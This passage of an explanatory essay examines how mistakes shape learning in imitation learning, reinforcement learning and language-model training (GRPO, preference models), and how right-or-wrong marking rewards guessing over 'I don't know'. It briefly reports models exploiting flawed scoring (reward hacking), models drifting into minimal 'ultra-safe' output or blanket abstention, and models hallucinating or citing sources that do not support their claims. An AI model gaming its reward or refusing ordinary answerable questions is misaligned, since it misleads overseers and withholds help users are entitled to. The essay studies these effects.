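If the program got back on course immediately after each mistake, the loss would be εT, which is 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive would double that loss, but it quadruples the loss if the program stays off course, because there are twice as many chances to go wrong and twice as many steps to spend off course afterwards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general upper limit of εT² on the extra loss from copying, or 10 in this example, and show that growth with the square of T can't be ruled out.

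Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, corrects the learner on its own mistakes. It first trains a program on the expert's recordings. The program then drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it got into. The algorithm adds these corrections to the recordings, trains a new program on everything and repeats the process. In a racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger worked better than earlier methods.

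For a program with an error rate of ε in the situations it gets itself into, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But if the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, the expert can't recover either. Then u can be as large as T, and the guarantee for learning from one's own mistakes is no better than for plain copying.

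Even in the recoverable case, the program doesn't strictly need to make mistakes itself, but it does need examples of the situations they lead to. Its own mistakes are a convenient source of these, but an expert could also steer onto the verge on purpose and show how to get back.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain copying is better than its reputation. They analyse copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program by ln(1/p) when it gave the expert's actual choice a probability of p. The penalty is 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Developers train language models to predict text in the same way. With this loss, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the copy falls short of the expert by at most

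8R × ln(2N/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, N the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. With 1,024 policies, a total reward of up to 100 and 95% confidence, about 8,500 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of no more than 1 point. If the task becomes twice as long and R doubles, the learner needs twice as many demonstrations, whereas the older analysis called for four times as many.

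The two results are compatible. The εT² ceiling is based on a fixed error rate per step, but longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the same number of demonstrations can produce a lower error rate. Foster and colleagues show that the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. In the driving example, a program with a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at any point in the 100 steps would lose at most 0.1 on average, even if it never recovered from a mistake.

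This reply makes three assumptions. The expert's policy must be among the candidates, so that a perfect copy is possible. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. The program must use the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task doesn't require a larger set of candidate policies. Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, correcting the learner on its own mistakes brings no general improvement. If each step has separate parameters, correction can help again. If the expert's behaviour varies, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length, with or without correction.

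In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse on longer tasks, as the theory predicts. The results for generating text were less clear-cut. People who write text also don't satisfy the second assumption, since the same person may continue the same sentence in many ways. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because a program that can't reproduce the expert exactly will eventually go off course and must then be able to recover. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not account for this. They have shown that a learner with an ideal set of candidates can become competent from demonstrations alone, so not every learner needs to make its own mistakes.

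### Mistakes that end learning

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that a learner can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. This makes premise 1, that mistakes are survivable, true by definition. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

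Cohen and colleagues considered agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that they eventually do as well as anyone could from the position they have reached, in any environment that a computer could simulate. The standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it by making the best of its situation. They proved that an agent guaranteed to meet this standard will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is incapacitated in this sense if it no longer gets recurring opportunities to destroy itself, which would be a severe loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world.

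The proof goes roughly as follows. Suppose the agent tries an action n times, gets poor results, and never tries it again. For all it has seen, it could be in a world where the next attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. In that world the agent would fail to become optimal, so an agent with the guarantee has to keep trying every action. If one of those actions has a probability of at least p of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With p = 1/1,000, this limit is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

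The theorem assumes that no sequence of actions in the agent's actual world leads to nearly perfect rewards for ever. Few people would dispute this about the real world. The demand for asymptotic optimality is easier to reject. One of the paper's three authors rejected it as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough and was bothered that he could never find out. He was right not to try, even though an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal would have had to. An agent that weighs the expected benefit of exploring against the risk may also reasonably stop exploring, though it might then miss something good.

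Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, called Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. This guarantee holds only if the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers. The agent is also an idealisation that weighs every computable model of the world, which no real computer could do. The mentor must also avoid the dangers in question. People often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions without recognising the danger, just because the sequence is complicated and unfamiliar, so a mentor who can act safely may be unable to warn about every danger.

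*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets a goal that addresses catastrophes more directly. At each of T steps, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it throughout. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach 0 as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking proportion of steps.

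This is a much stricter goal than making mistakes rare on average. If an agent has a 1 in T chance of catastrophe at each of T steps, its average risk per step approaches zero as T grows. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps is only about 37%, whether T is a thousand or a million.

To make use of the mentor's advice in new situations, the agent relies on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, doing now what the mentor would have done in x′ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

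L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. With L = 0.01 and a distance of 0.5, the loss is at most 0.005. This is a precise relative of premise 4, the claim that caution extends to situations a person has never met, but here it is an assumption. A cook who has learned to run water over a burn and then pours it on burning oil has treated two situations as close when they are far apart in the way that matters. The agent doesn't need to know the right way to measure distance, but there has to be one.

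Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that asking for help doesn't always work. For some sets of possible mentor policies, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. But a simple algorithm brings both the regret and the rate of asking towards 0 when the mentor's policy comes from a known set that is learnable in the ordinary sense. One example is a set about which an opponent in Littlestone's setting could force only a limited number of mistakes.

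That algorithm learns to avoid catastrophe without ever observing how risky its own actions were. All of its information comes from watching what the mentor does when asked, whereas a system trained to avoid repeating past disasters can learn only after a disaster has happened. However, the algorithm's guarantee is only as good as the mentor, and an agent with a careless mentor will approach the same level of carelessness. The algorithm also needs someone to be available whenever it asks, even if it asks less and less often.

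### The 85% rule

Some people take a different kind of result to mean that a certain number of mistakes is ideal. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) asked how difficult training should be for a learner to improve as fast as possible. They studied tasks in which the learner sorts examples into two classes, such as dots moving left or right, and improves by gradient descent, adjusting its parameters in small steps that reduce its errors.

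The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose an example lies at a distance d from the boundary between the classes. The learner perceives this distance with random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and makes an error when the noise pushes the example across the boundary. Writing x for d/s, the error rate is

E = Φ(−x),

the chance that a value from a bell curve falls more than x standard deviations below the average. Training makes the learner more precise, which reduces s. The speed at which errors fall as precision improves is proportional to

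x × e^(−x²/2).

This is largest when x = 1. The error rate is then Φ(−1), or 15.87%, so the learner is right about 84% of the time, which the title rounds to 85%.

Very easy and very hard examples teach little, and the calculation reflects this. At x = 3 the learner is already almost always right, so a bit more precision changes almost nothing, and the formula gives a speed of 0.03. At x = 0.1 the learner is wrong 46% of the time and would still be close to guessing with a bit more precision, so the speed is only 0.10. At x = 1 the speed is 0.61.

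The figure applies only when there are two classes, the learner improves by gradient descent, and the trainer can keep making the examples harder as the learner gets better. It also depends on the shape of the noise. If large errors of perception are more common than under a bell curve, the same calculation can give a best error rate of 18% (for Laplace noise) or 25% (for Cauchy noise).

The rule also concerns only the speed of learning, and the pigeons that learned to tell red from green with hardly any errors show that learning can succeed well away from this optimum. The ideal examples are moderately difficult, and a learner gets some of them wrong, but the calculation does not show that the errors themselves cause the learning. Finally, the calculation leaves out the harm that errors do. By the caution threshold, acting on 85% certainty is reckless when a mistake does 99 times as much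 harm as a success does good, so a trainee can usefully fail 15% of the time in a simulator but not with real burning oil.

*A Precision Computational Framework for sLORETA Neurofeedback in Mild Cognitive Impairment* nevertheless lowers the success rate by another 15 points to get a "70% rule" for patients with mild cognitive impairment, who train by trying to change their own brain activity. Easier training may well suit these patients, but the derivation doesn't support a lower success rate. In the formula, a learner with noisier perception needs easier examples, but its best error rate is still 15.87%.

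## What does a mistake change in a model trained by reward?

The 85% rule applies to learners that improve by gradient descent. Language models also learn this way, so we can calculate how a single mistake changes them. We can use this calculation to test premise 5, that AI training responds only to right and wrong. The result differs between stages of training.

### How next-word prediction corrects a mistake

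During pretraining, a language model processes a passage and predicts each word before it comes. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, z, and converts the scores to probabilities. The probability of a word is

p = e^z / (the sum of e^z over all words),

so raising the score of one word takes probability away from the others.

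The loss is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The change in scores that reduces this loss fastest raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other word's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it.

Suppose a passage begins "To put out burning oil, reach for the", and the model gives "tap" a probability of 60%, "lid" 30% and "flour" 10%. The next word is "lid", so training raises the score for "lid" by 0.7 and lowers the scores for "tap" by 0.6 and "flour" by 0.1, all multiplied by a small learning rate. If the model had given "tap" 90%, training would have lowered the score for "tap" by 0.9, multiplied by the same rate.

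In another passage, the model gives "parsley" a 60% probability as the garnish for a soup, and the next word is "chives". The score of "parsley" goes down by 0.6, the same amount as "tap", even though the "tap" mistake could burn down a kitchen and this one is harmless. Pretraining corrects confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, which resembles the hypercorrection effect in people, but the size of the correction doesn't depend on how much harm the mistake could do.

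The severity of a mistake can still affect training indirectly, through the text. People write more warnings about oil fires than about garnishes, so a model gets more corrections on that subject. But those corrections move the model towards whatever people wrote, so a passage that recommended water for an oil fire would raise the score of "tap".

### Comparing reward with expectation

In reinforcement learning, there is no passage to supply the right answer. The system gets a number and compares it with what it expected:

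prediction error = reward received − reward expected.

A learner that expects a reward of 0.9 and gets 0 has an error of −0.9, and one that expects 0.2 and gets 0 has an error of −0.2. Each then moves its expectation part of the way towards the reward it got. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first expectation falls to 0.81 and the second to 0.18. A learner that fully expected to fail has an error of 0, so its expectation stays the same. People make a correction of the same form, r × e, when they steer a dot to a target.

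Unlike the loss in pretraining, this formula can account for how severe a mistake is. If a fire scores −1,000, the prediction error is about −1,000. The person who designs the reward decides whether a fire scores −1,000 or 0.

Neuroscientists have found a similar signal in the brain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of dopamine neurons reflects errors in predicting reward. In monkeys, these neurons fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly and did not respond to juice that an earlier cue had predicted. When the predicted juice failed to arrive, they fired less than usual.

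The parallel has limits. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing can rise much further than it can fall, whereas a computed error can be as negative as a developer likes. An animal's nervous system determines how bad a burn is, but a developer has to decide how bad an AI system's mistake is. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, add that dopamine affects learning from reward and from punishment differently.

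Results from one study suggest that people and networks can respond differently to misleading feedback. The researchers analysed data from 292 people who chose between two options, one with a 75% chance of reward and the other with a 25% chance. The odds swapped from time to time. After a swap, everyone at first followed recent feedback more closely than the true odds, but 99.3% recovered, after about ten choices on average. When the researchers trained standard neural networks on data with 40% of the labels corrupted, the networks increasingly memorised the wrong labels. The comparison is loose because these networks learned from labels, not rewards.

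### From prediction errors to behaviour

A learner that only updated its expectations would get better at predicting its failures without having fewer of them. Policy gradient methods use the error to change the policy itself. The error for a particular attempt is its advantage, meaning how much better or worse it scored than expected. For each attempt,

change in parameters = learning rate × advantage × g,

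where g is the direction in which the logarithm of the attempt's probability rises fastest. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Doubling the advantage doubles the change.

The training rule has to subtract the expected reward first. If success scored 101 and failure scored 100, a rule that used these raw scores would push up the probability of everything the model tried, including failures, and the difference between the two would show only over a great many attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting a baseline, such as the expected reward, leaves the average update unchanged but makes single updates less erratic. A failure then counts against an attempt only to the extent that it scores below the model's usual reward.

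Developers need to estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, typically trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources. GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the group's average score as the expected reward.

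### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times, and a checking program gives 1 to each of two correct attempts and 0 to each of six wrong ones. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is

√(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

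- correct attempt: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58

The wrong attempts may have little in common. In one, the model reasons correctly for a page and then writes 41 instead of 14 in the last line. In another, it invents a theorem. Both get −0.58, and GRPO applies this figure to every word of the attempt, so the update makes the page of correct reasoning less likely along with the error.

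Comparing several attempts partly makes up for this. If a sound first step occurs in the two correct attempts and one wrong one, its advantages total 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.89, and the model becomes more likely to take that step. If it occurs in one correct attempt and four wrong ones, the total is −0.58, and the model becomes less likely to take it. Over many groups, such chance effects tend to cancel out, as long as attempts that contain the step succeed more often than attempts that don't.

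When an action appears in both successful and failed attempts, the rewards and penalties for it sometimes don't cancel out. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes work by Deng and colleagues on models that search for information, whose successes and failures can share many actions. Training these models suppressed correct behaviour along with the failures, and eventually collapsed.

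The length of an attempt also affects the correction. The original GRPO averages over the words of an attempt, so −0.58 comes to −0.0058 per word for a slip in a 100-word answer, but only a tenth of that, −0.00058, for a 1,000-word invention. If answers keep getting longer while accuracy stays the same, *What Broke & Why* recommends a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes this benefit to long wrong answers and also drops the division by the standard deviation.

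That division makes the penalty for a mistake depend on how the other attempts went:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no update |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | no update | none |

If a model attempts each problem eight times, a single mistake on a problem it otherwise solves gets seven times the penalty of a mistake on a problem it solves only once. An unexpected failure counts for more, as in the formula for prediction error.

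*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which nearly all the attempts agree. The bias is smaller than it looks in the table, because the −2.65 applies to only one attempt. Bay and Yearick prove that, when rewards take only two values, the total update for a question is the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average g of the correct attempts and the average g of the wrong ones. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one attempt in eight is wrong and 0.5 when four are, so an evenly split question still tends to change the model most. Without the division, the multipliers would be 0.11 and 0.25, so the evenly split question would count for relatively more.

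### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0. The formula then gives 0/0, which *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) treats as undefined, and the training program skips the question. The model learns nothing from the eight mistakes, however bad they were, and the same happens if all eight attempts succeed.

Unanimous groups are common. If the model's chance of success is p, all G attempts in a group agree with probability

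pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

With eight attempts, the chance of no update is less than 1% when the success rate p is 50%, but 66% when p is 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to a model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems and found that 44% of groups would produce no update. In the training runs that *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) analyses, the hardest questions contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run and easy ones to 5.26. Training on correctness alone therefore teaches a model least about the questions it gets wrong most often.

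A model that makes a mistake once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of making it in any group of eight, so 99.2% of groups contain no information about it. When the mistake does occur, its advantage is −2.65 regardless of severity, the same for a misplaced decimal point as for instructions for starting a fire.

### Binary feedback as a choice of reward

The advantage in the policy gradient formula can be any number, not just one of two values, and developers have trained models with many kinds of reward. The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* were scores from another model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with GRPO on 16 attempts per question. One of the rewards was the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language, so if that language was English, reasoning that was 90% English earned 0.9. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and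 colleagues, 2025) used a slightly modified GRPO with a reward that also depends on the model's stated confidence.

Whether the signal is binary therefore depends on the choice of reward, not on the method. DeepSeek had good reason to choose a simple check of correctness for maths and programming, because a model can learn to exploit flaws in a more elaborate scoring system (reward hacking). The simple check also worked well. An early version of the model, trained only on correctness and format, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition.

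Still, GRPO limits what a developer can achieve by changing the reward. Suppose a developer tries to make the model more careful by scoring every wrong answer −99 instead of 0. In the example with two correct attempts, the mean becomes −74 and the standard deviation 43.3, but the advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out any flat penalty.

To reflect severity, the reward needs at least three values. Suppose a model gives eight answers about what to do with a pan of burning oil. Two are correct and score 1, five contain harmless slips and score 0, and one recommends water and scores −10. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 3.43, so the advantages are +0.58 for a correct answer, +0.29 for a slip and −2.63 for the dangerous answer. The update now makes only the dangerous answer less likely, but it also makes the slips more likely, because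 they scored above the group's average.

If the dangerous answer scores −1,000 instead, its advantage only changes from −2.63 to −2.65, the limit for a group of eight. The correct answers and the slips both get about +0.38, so the model learns almost nothing about the difference between them. Without division by the standard deviation, the dangerous answer's advantage would have gone from −9 to −875. A developer who wants training to reflect how bad a mistake was should therefore be cautious about this division.

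However, very large penalties also cause problems. In *RLNVR* (2025), penalties that added up to −2.8, with rewards of only 0.1 to 0.8, led models to produce minimal, "ultra-safe" output. The simulated robot with the heaviest penalty for falling also walked worst.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Since correct and wrong attempts both change a model, researchers have asked how much each contributes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts per problem. Each correct attempt scored +1 and each wrong one −1. One version of each model learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its wrong ones.

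Before it was trained by reward, a model specialised in mathematics solved 63.2% of the test problems on a single try. Learning only from wrong answers raised this to 75.7%, compared with 74.1% for learning only from correct answers and 76.3% for GRPO, which used both. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 tries was 96.9% before training. It stayed there after the model learned from wrong answers, but fell to 91.2% after it learned from correct ones, because rewarding correct answers made the model concentrate on solutions it had already found and lose some of the others.

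Penalising a wrong answer can move a model towards the right one, as the burning oil example shows. Suppose the model gives "tap" 60%, "lid" 30% and "flour" 10%, answers "tap" and gets a reward of −1. According to Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the score of "tap" falls in proportion to 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The other scores rise in proportion to their own probabilities, "lid" by 0.18 and "flour" by 0.06 on the same scale. The model moves towards the right answer only because it already rated "lid" above "flour". If it had rated them the other way round, the penalty would have raised the score of "flour" most, even though flour can flare up on burning oil.

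If the model had been more confident in "tap", pretraining would have corrected the mistake more, but training by reward would have corrected it less. At 90%, the score for "tap" would have fallen by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.24 at 60%. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage of learning from wrong answers, because a wrong answer contains many words that the model is rightly sure of, such as those that ordinary grammar requires, and the penalty barely affects them. They argue that PPO and GRPO behave in broadly the same way. I think the drawback is that the penalty also barely affects a confident false belief.

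Later work confirms that training on wrong answers helps only a model that already has good alternatives. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison with a general-purpose model. On maths, training on wrong answers alone raised its score from 40.8% to 68.7%, close to the 71.0% it reached with both kinds. On a set of logic puzzles, the model solved only 1.5% before training. Training on both kinds of answer raised this to 42.6% and training on correct answers alone raised it to 24.8%, but training on wrong answers alone left it at 1.5%.

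*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three models and found that each did better when it learned from both correct and wrong answers than from either alone. When one model learned only from wrong answers, it began to produce garbled characters, because the penalties kept moving probability from likely words to irrelevant ones. When the same model learned only from correct answers, it began guessing without working through the problem. In a maths model, giving wrong answers twice the weight of correct ones worked best, but giving them much more weight made the model overly cautious and slow to learn.

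With a fixed penalty of −1, a model can learn even when all its attempts at a problem fail, which it can't do with GRPO. But *NGRPO* (2025) reports that such a penalty can easily make training collapse, with the model getting more and more answers wrong.

The results of training on correct answers alone matter more for the claim that learning requires mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' model improved from 63.2% to 74.1% and Wu and colleagues' from 1.5% to 24.8%. Both models made many mistakes during training, but none of those mistakes contributed to any update.

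A model may learn more from a plausible mistake than from a more harmful one. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) criticise existing methods for treating a trivial formatting error like a deeply flawed argument. They trained one model to write convincing solutions that ended in wrong answers, then trained three others to prefer correct solutions to these. All three did better on average than versions that had only been through reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved by an average of 2.03% on mathematical tests. This approach ranks mistakes by plausibility, so a subtle error about a garnish would rank above an obvious one about burning oil.

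### What a preference leaves out

Developers also train models on preferences when no program can check the answer, for example when the question is which of two replies is more helpful. A person or another model compares the replies and records the better one. A separate reward model then learns to give each reply a score, r, so that the predicted chance of reply A beating reply B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

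Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Training it is like training a language model to predict the next word when there are only two options. If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that either one wins is 50%, and the correction raises the winner's score by 0.5 and lowers the loser's by 0.5. If the winner was already ahead by 2 points, each score changes by only 0.12.

Suppose someone compares two replies with chip recipes, one of which makes slightly crisper chips, and then two replies about an oil fire, one recommending a lid and the other water. Each comparison records only which reply won. If the two replies in each pair start with equal scores, both comparisons lead to a correction of 0.5.

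Asking more people recovers only part of the missing information. If 95 out of 100 people prefer the crisper chips and 95 out of 100 prefer the lid, the best-fitting gap in both cases is ln(95/5), about 2.9 points. The gap measures how consistently people agree. Agreement often increases with the size of a difference, because people overlook small differences more easily, but nearly everyone can also agree about a trivial difference.

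The reward model's scores can take many values, so reinforcement learning that uses them isn't binary. But a large gap between two scores doesn't necessarily mean that the worse reply would do much harm. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also uses only the record of which reply won.

DeepSeek's training shows where information about the size of a mistake gets lost. To prepare 66,000 comparisons about helpfulness, the company had a language model judge each pair of replies four times and averaged the results. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, then trained the reward model with a pairwise loss, which in its standard form ignores how large the difference was. A developer could preserve the size of the difference by requiring a wider gap in reward when the preference is stronger. For safety,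 DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with replies labelled either "safe" or "unsafe", so a slightly unsafe reply and a disastrous one got the same label.

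## What happens when answers are marked only right or wrong?

When a model doesn't know an answer, the best response is often to say so. A binary reward, which scores a correct answer 1 and everything else 0, gives no credit for this, while a guess with a chance p of being right scores p on average. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model asked for a person's birthday when it has no idea of the date. Any date it guesses has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that admits it doesn't know.

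However the model spreads probability across the possible answers, its best guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". One of the answers must be correct, so at least one has a chance of scoring 1, while "I don't know" has none.

Marking answers only right or wrong trains a model to stop saying "I don't know". Suppose that in eight attempts at a question, a model gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". GRPO gives the "I don't know" an advantage of −0.58, the same as each wrong answer, so the model becomes less likely to say it again. In *TruthRL* (2025), a binary reward quickly brought abstention close to zero. *KARL* (2026) reports the same effect. Accuracy also rose in its experiments, because a model that always answers explores more of what it might know.

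### Why models make things up

Kalai and colleagues use this incentive to explain why hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, are so hard to remove. They first argue that hallucinations begin in pretraining. A good model rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so for each person 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one.

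*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share a newly pretrained model gets wrong should be at least about as large as the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it read was true. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because each capital appears many times.

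Kalai and colleagues point out that post-training could in principle remove all these errors, since a model can learn to abstain. But they argue that developers compare models using tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing a fabrication.

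When answers are marked only right or wrong, a model can outscore another despite making far more errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy was two percentage points higher, though it made nearly three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point, deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

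### Announcing the price of a mistake

Their remedy is the announced confidence threshold, t, with its charge of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the charge is 3, so a model with a chance p of being right can expect to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

by answering. That is +0.2 if p is 80%, −0.2 if p is 70%, and exactly 0 at 75%. It is the caution threshold with C = 3.

Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, for example in Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The new part is stating the penalty in the question. Without that, a model that is 80% sure has no way to determine whether it should answer, and a model that does well under one penalty will answer too often or too rarely under another. If the question gives the confidence threshold for answering, a single model can do best at every threshold.

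Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 SimpleQA questions and offered credit for abstaining, which works in the same way as a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The credits were equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

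The models abstained more as the threshold rose, so they do respond to stated stakes, but not enough. At the thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored worse than if they had declined every question. For a penalty of 9, this means that fewer than 90% of the answers they gave were right.

The same experiment shows how marking can discourage a useful precaution. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary marking this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have dropped it. When the questions stated the scoring, the precaution improved every model's score at every charge above 0. (With no charge, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, which helped too.)

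### How much the marking explains

The SimpleQA comparison is weak evidence that right-or-wrong marking causes hallucinations, because the two OpenAI models differ in many ways. The experiments that changed only the reward are better evidence, but they concern abstention in research models. A developer can also train a model with one scoring rule and test it with another. Kalai and colleagues reply that test scores influence decisions throughout development, including which data and algorithms to use. This is plausible, but it makes the link between a benchmark and a particular false answer rather indirect.

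A binary reward explains a model's improved answers better than it explains the model's confident tone. If the date is right, "Possibly 10 September, but I'm guessing" scores the same as "10 September", so sounding confident neither raises nor lowers the model's score.

Many hallucinations occur in long answers, where there is no single point at which a model could abstain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which tests models in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions with search, it cited sources wrongly in only 7% of cases, but in 29.5% the source did not support its claim. It is not clear that scoring blank answers 0 is what causes a model to misreport a document it has in front of it.

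A model can also become too cautious. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's language models, warns in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful either. In theory, a penalty for errors avoids this, because such a model scores 0 and one that answers when it is sure scores more. In training, however, a model can get stuck saying "I don't know".

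### Rewarding "I don't know"

The simplest alternative to a binary reward has three values, such as 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these values, answering scores better than abstaining, on average, only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. *TruthRL* found that models trained this way still abstained on a meaningful share of questions. But *KARL* found that a fixed three-value reward can make a model abstain far too much early in training and never recover.

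The cause is the way GRPO compares attempts. Suppose a model can't yet solve a problem, and in eight attempts it gives six wrong answers (reward −1) and says "I don't know" twice (reward 0). The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each "I don't know" has an advantage of +1.73. The model becomes more likely to give up on a problem that it might have learned to solve. Scoring "I don't know" −0.9 instead of 0 leaves the advantages in this group unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Once all eight attempts are "I don't know", GRPO makes no update, so the model keeps giving up on the problem.

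The size of the reward for abstaining matters when some attempts are correct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward during training, using the model's other attempts at the same question as a sign of whether it can answer correctly. This method preserved accuracy but beat the fixed three-valued reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

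### How often current models abstain

Released models differ widely in how they handle questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. The test's hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

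According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy recorded on the test at the time, 57%. Together, the two figures imply that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined about 6%. If each error lost it 1 point, it would score about 20 per 100 questions, but if each error lost it 3 points, it would score about −54. As Kalai and colleagues predict, the top accuracy score went to a model that nearly always answers. Guessing is evidently not necessary for general ability, though, since Claude Fable 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the same company's overall index.

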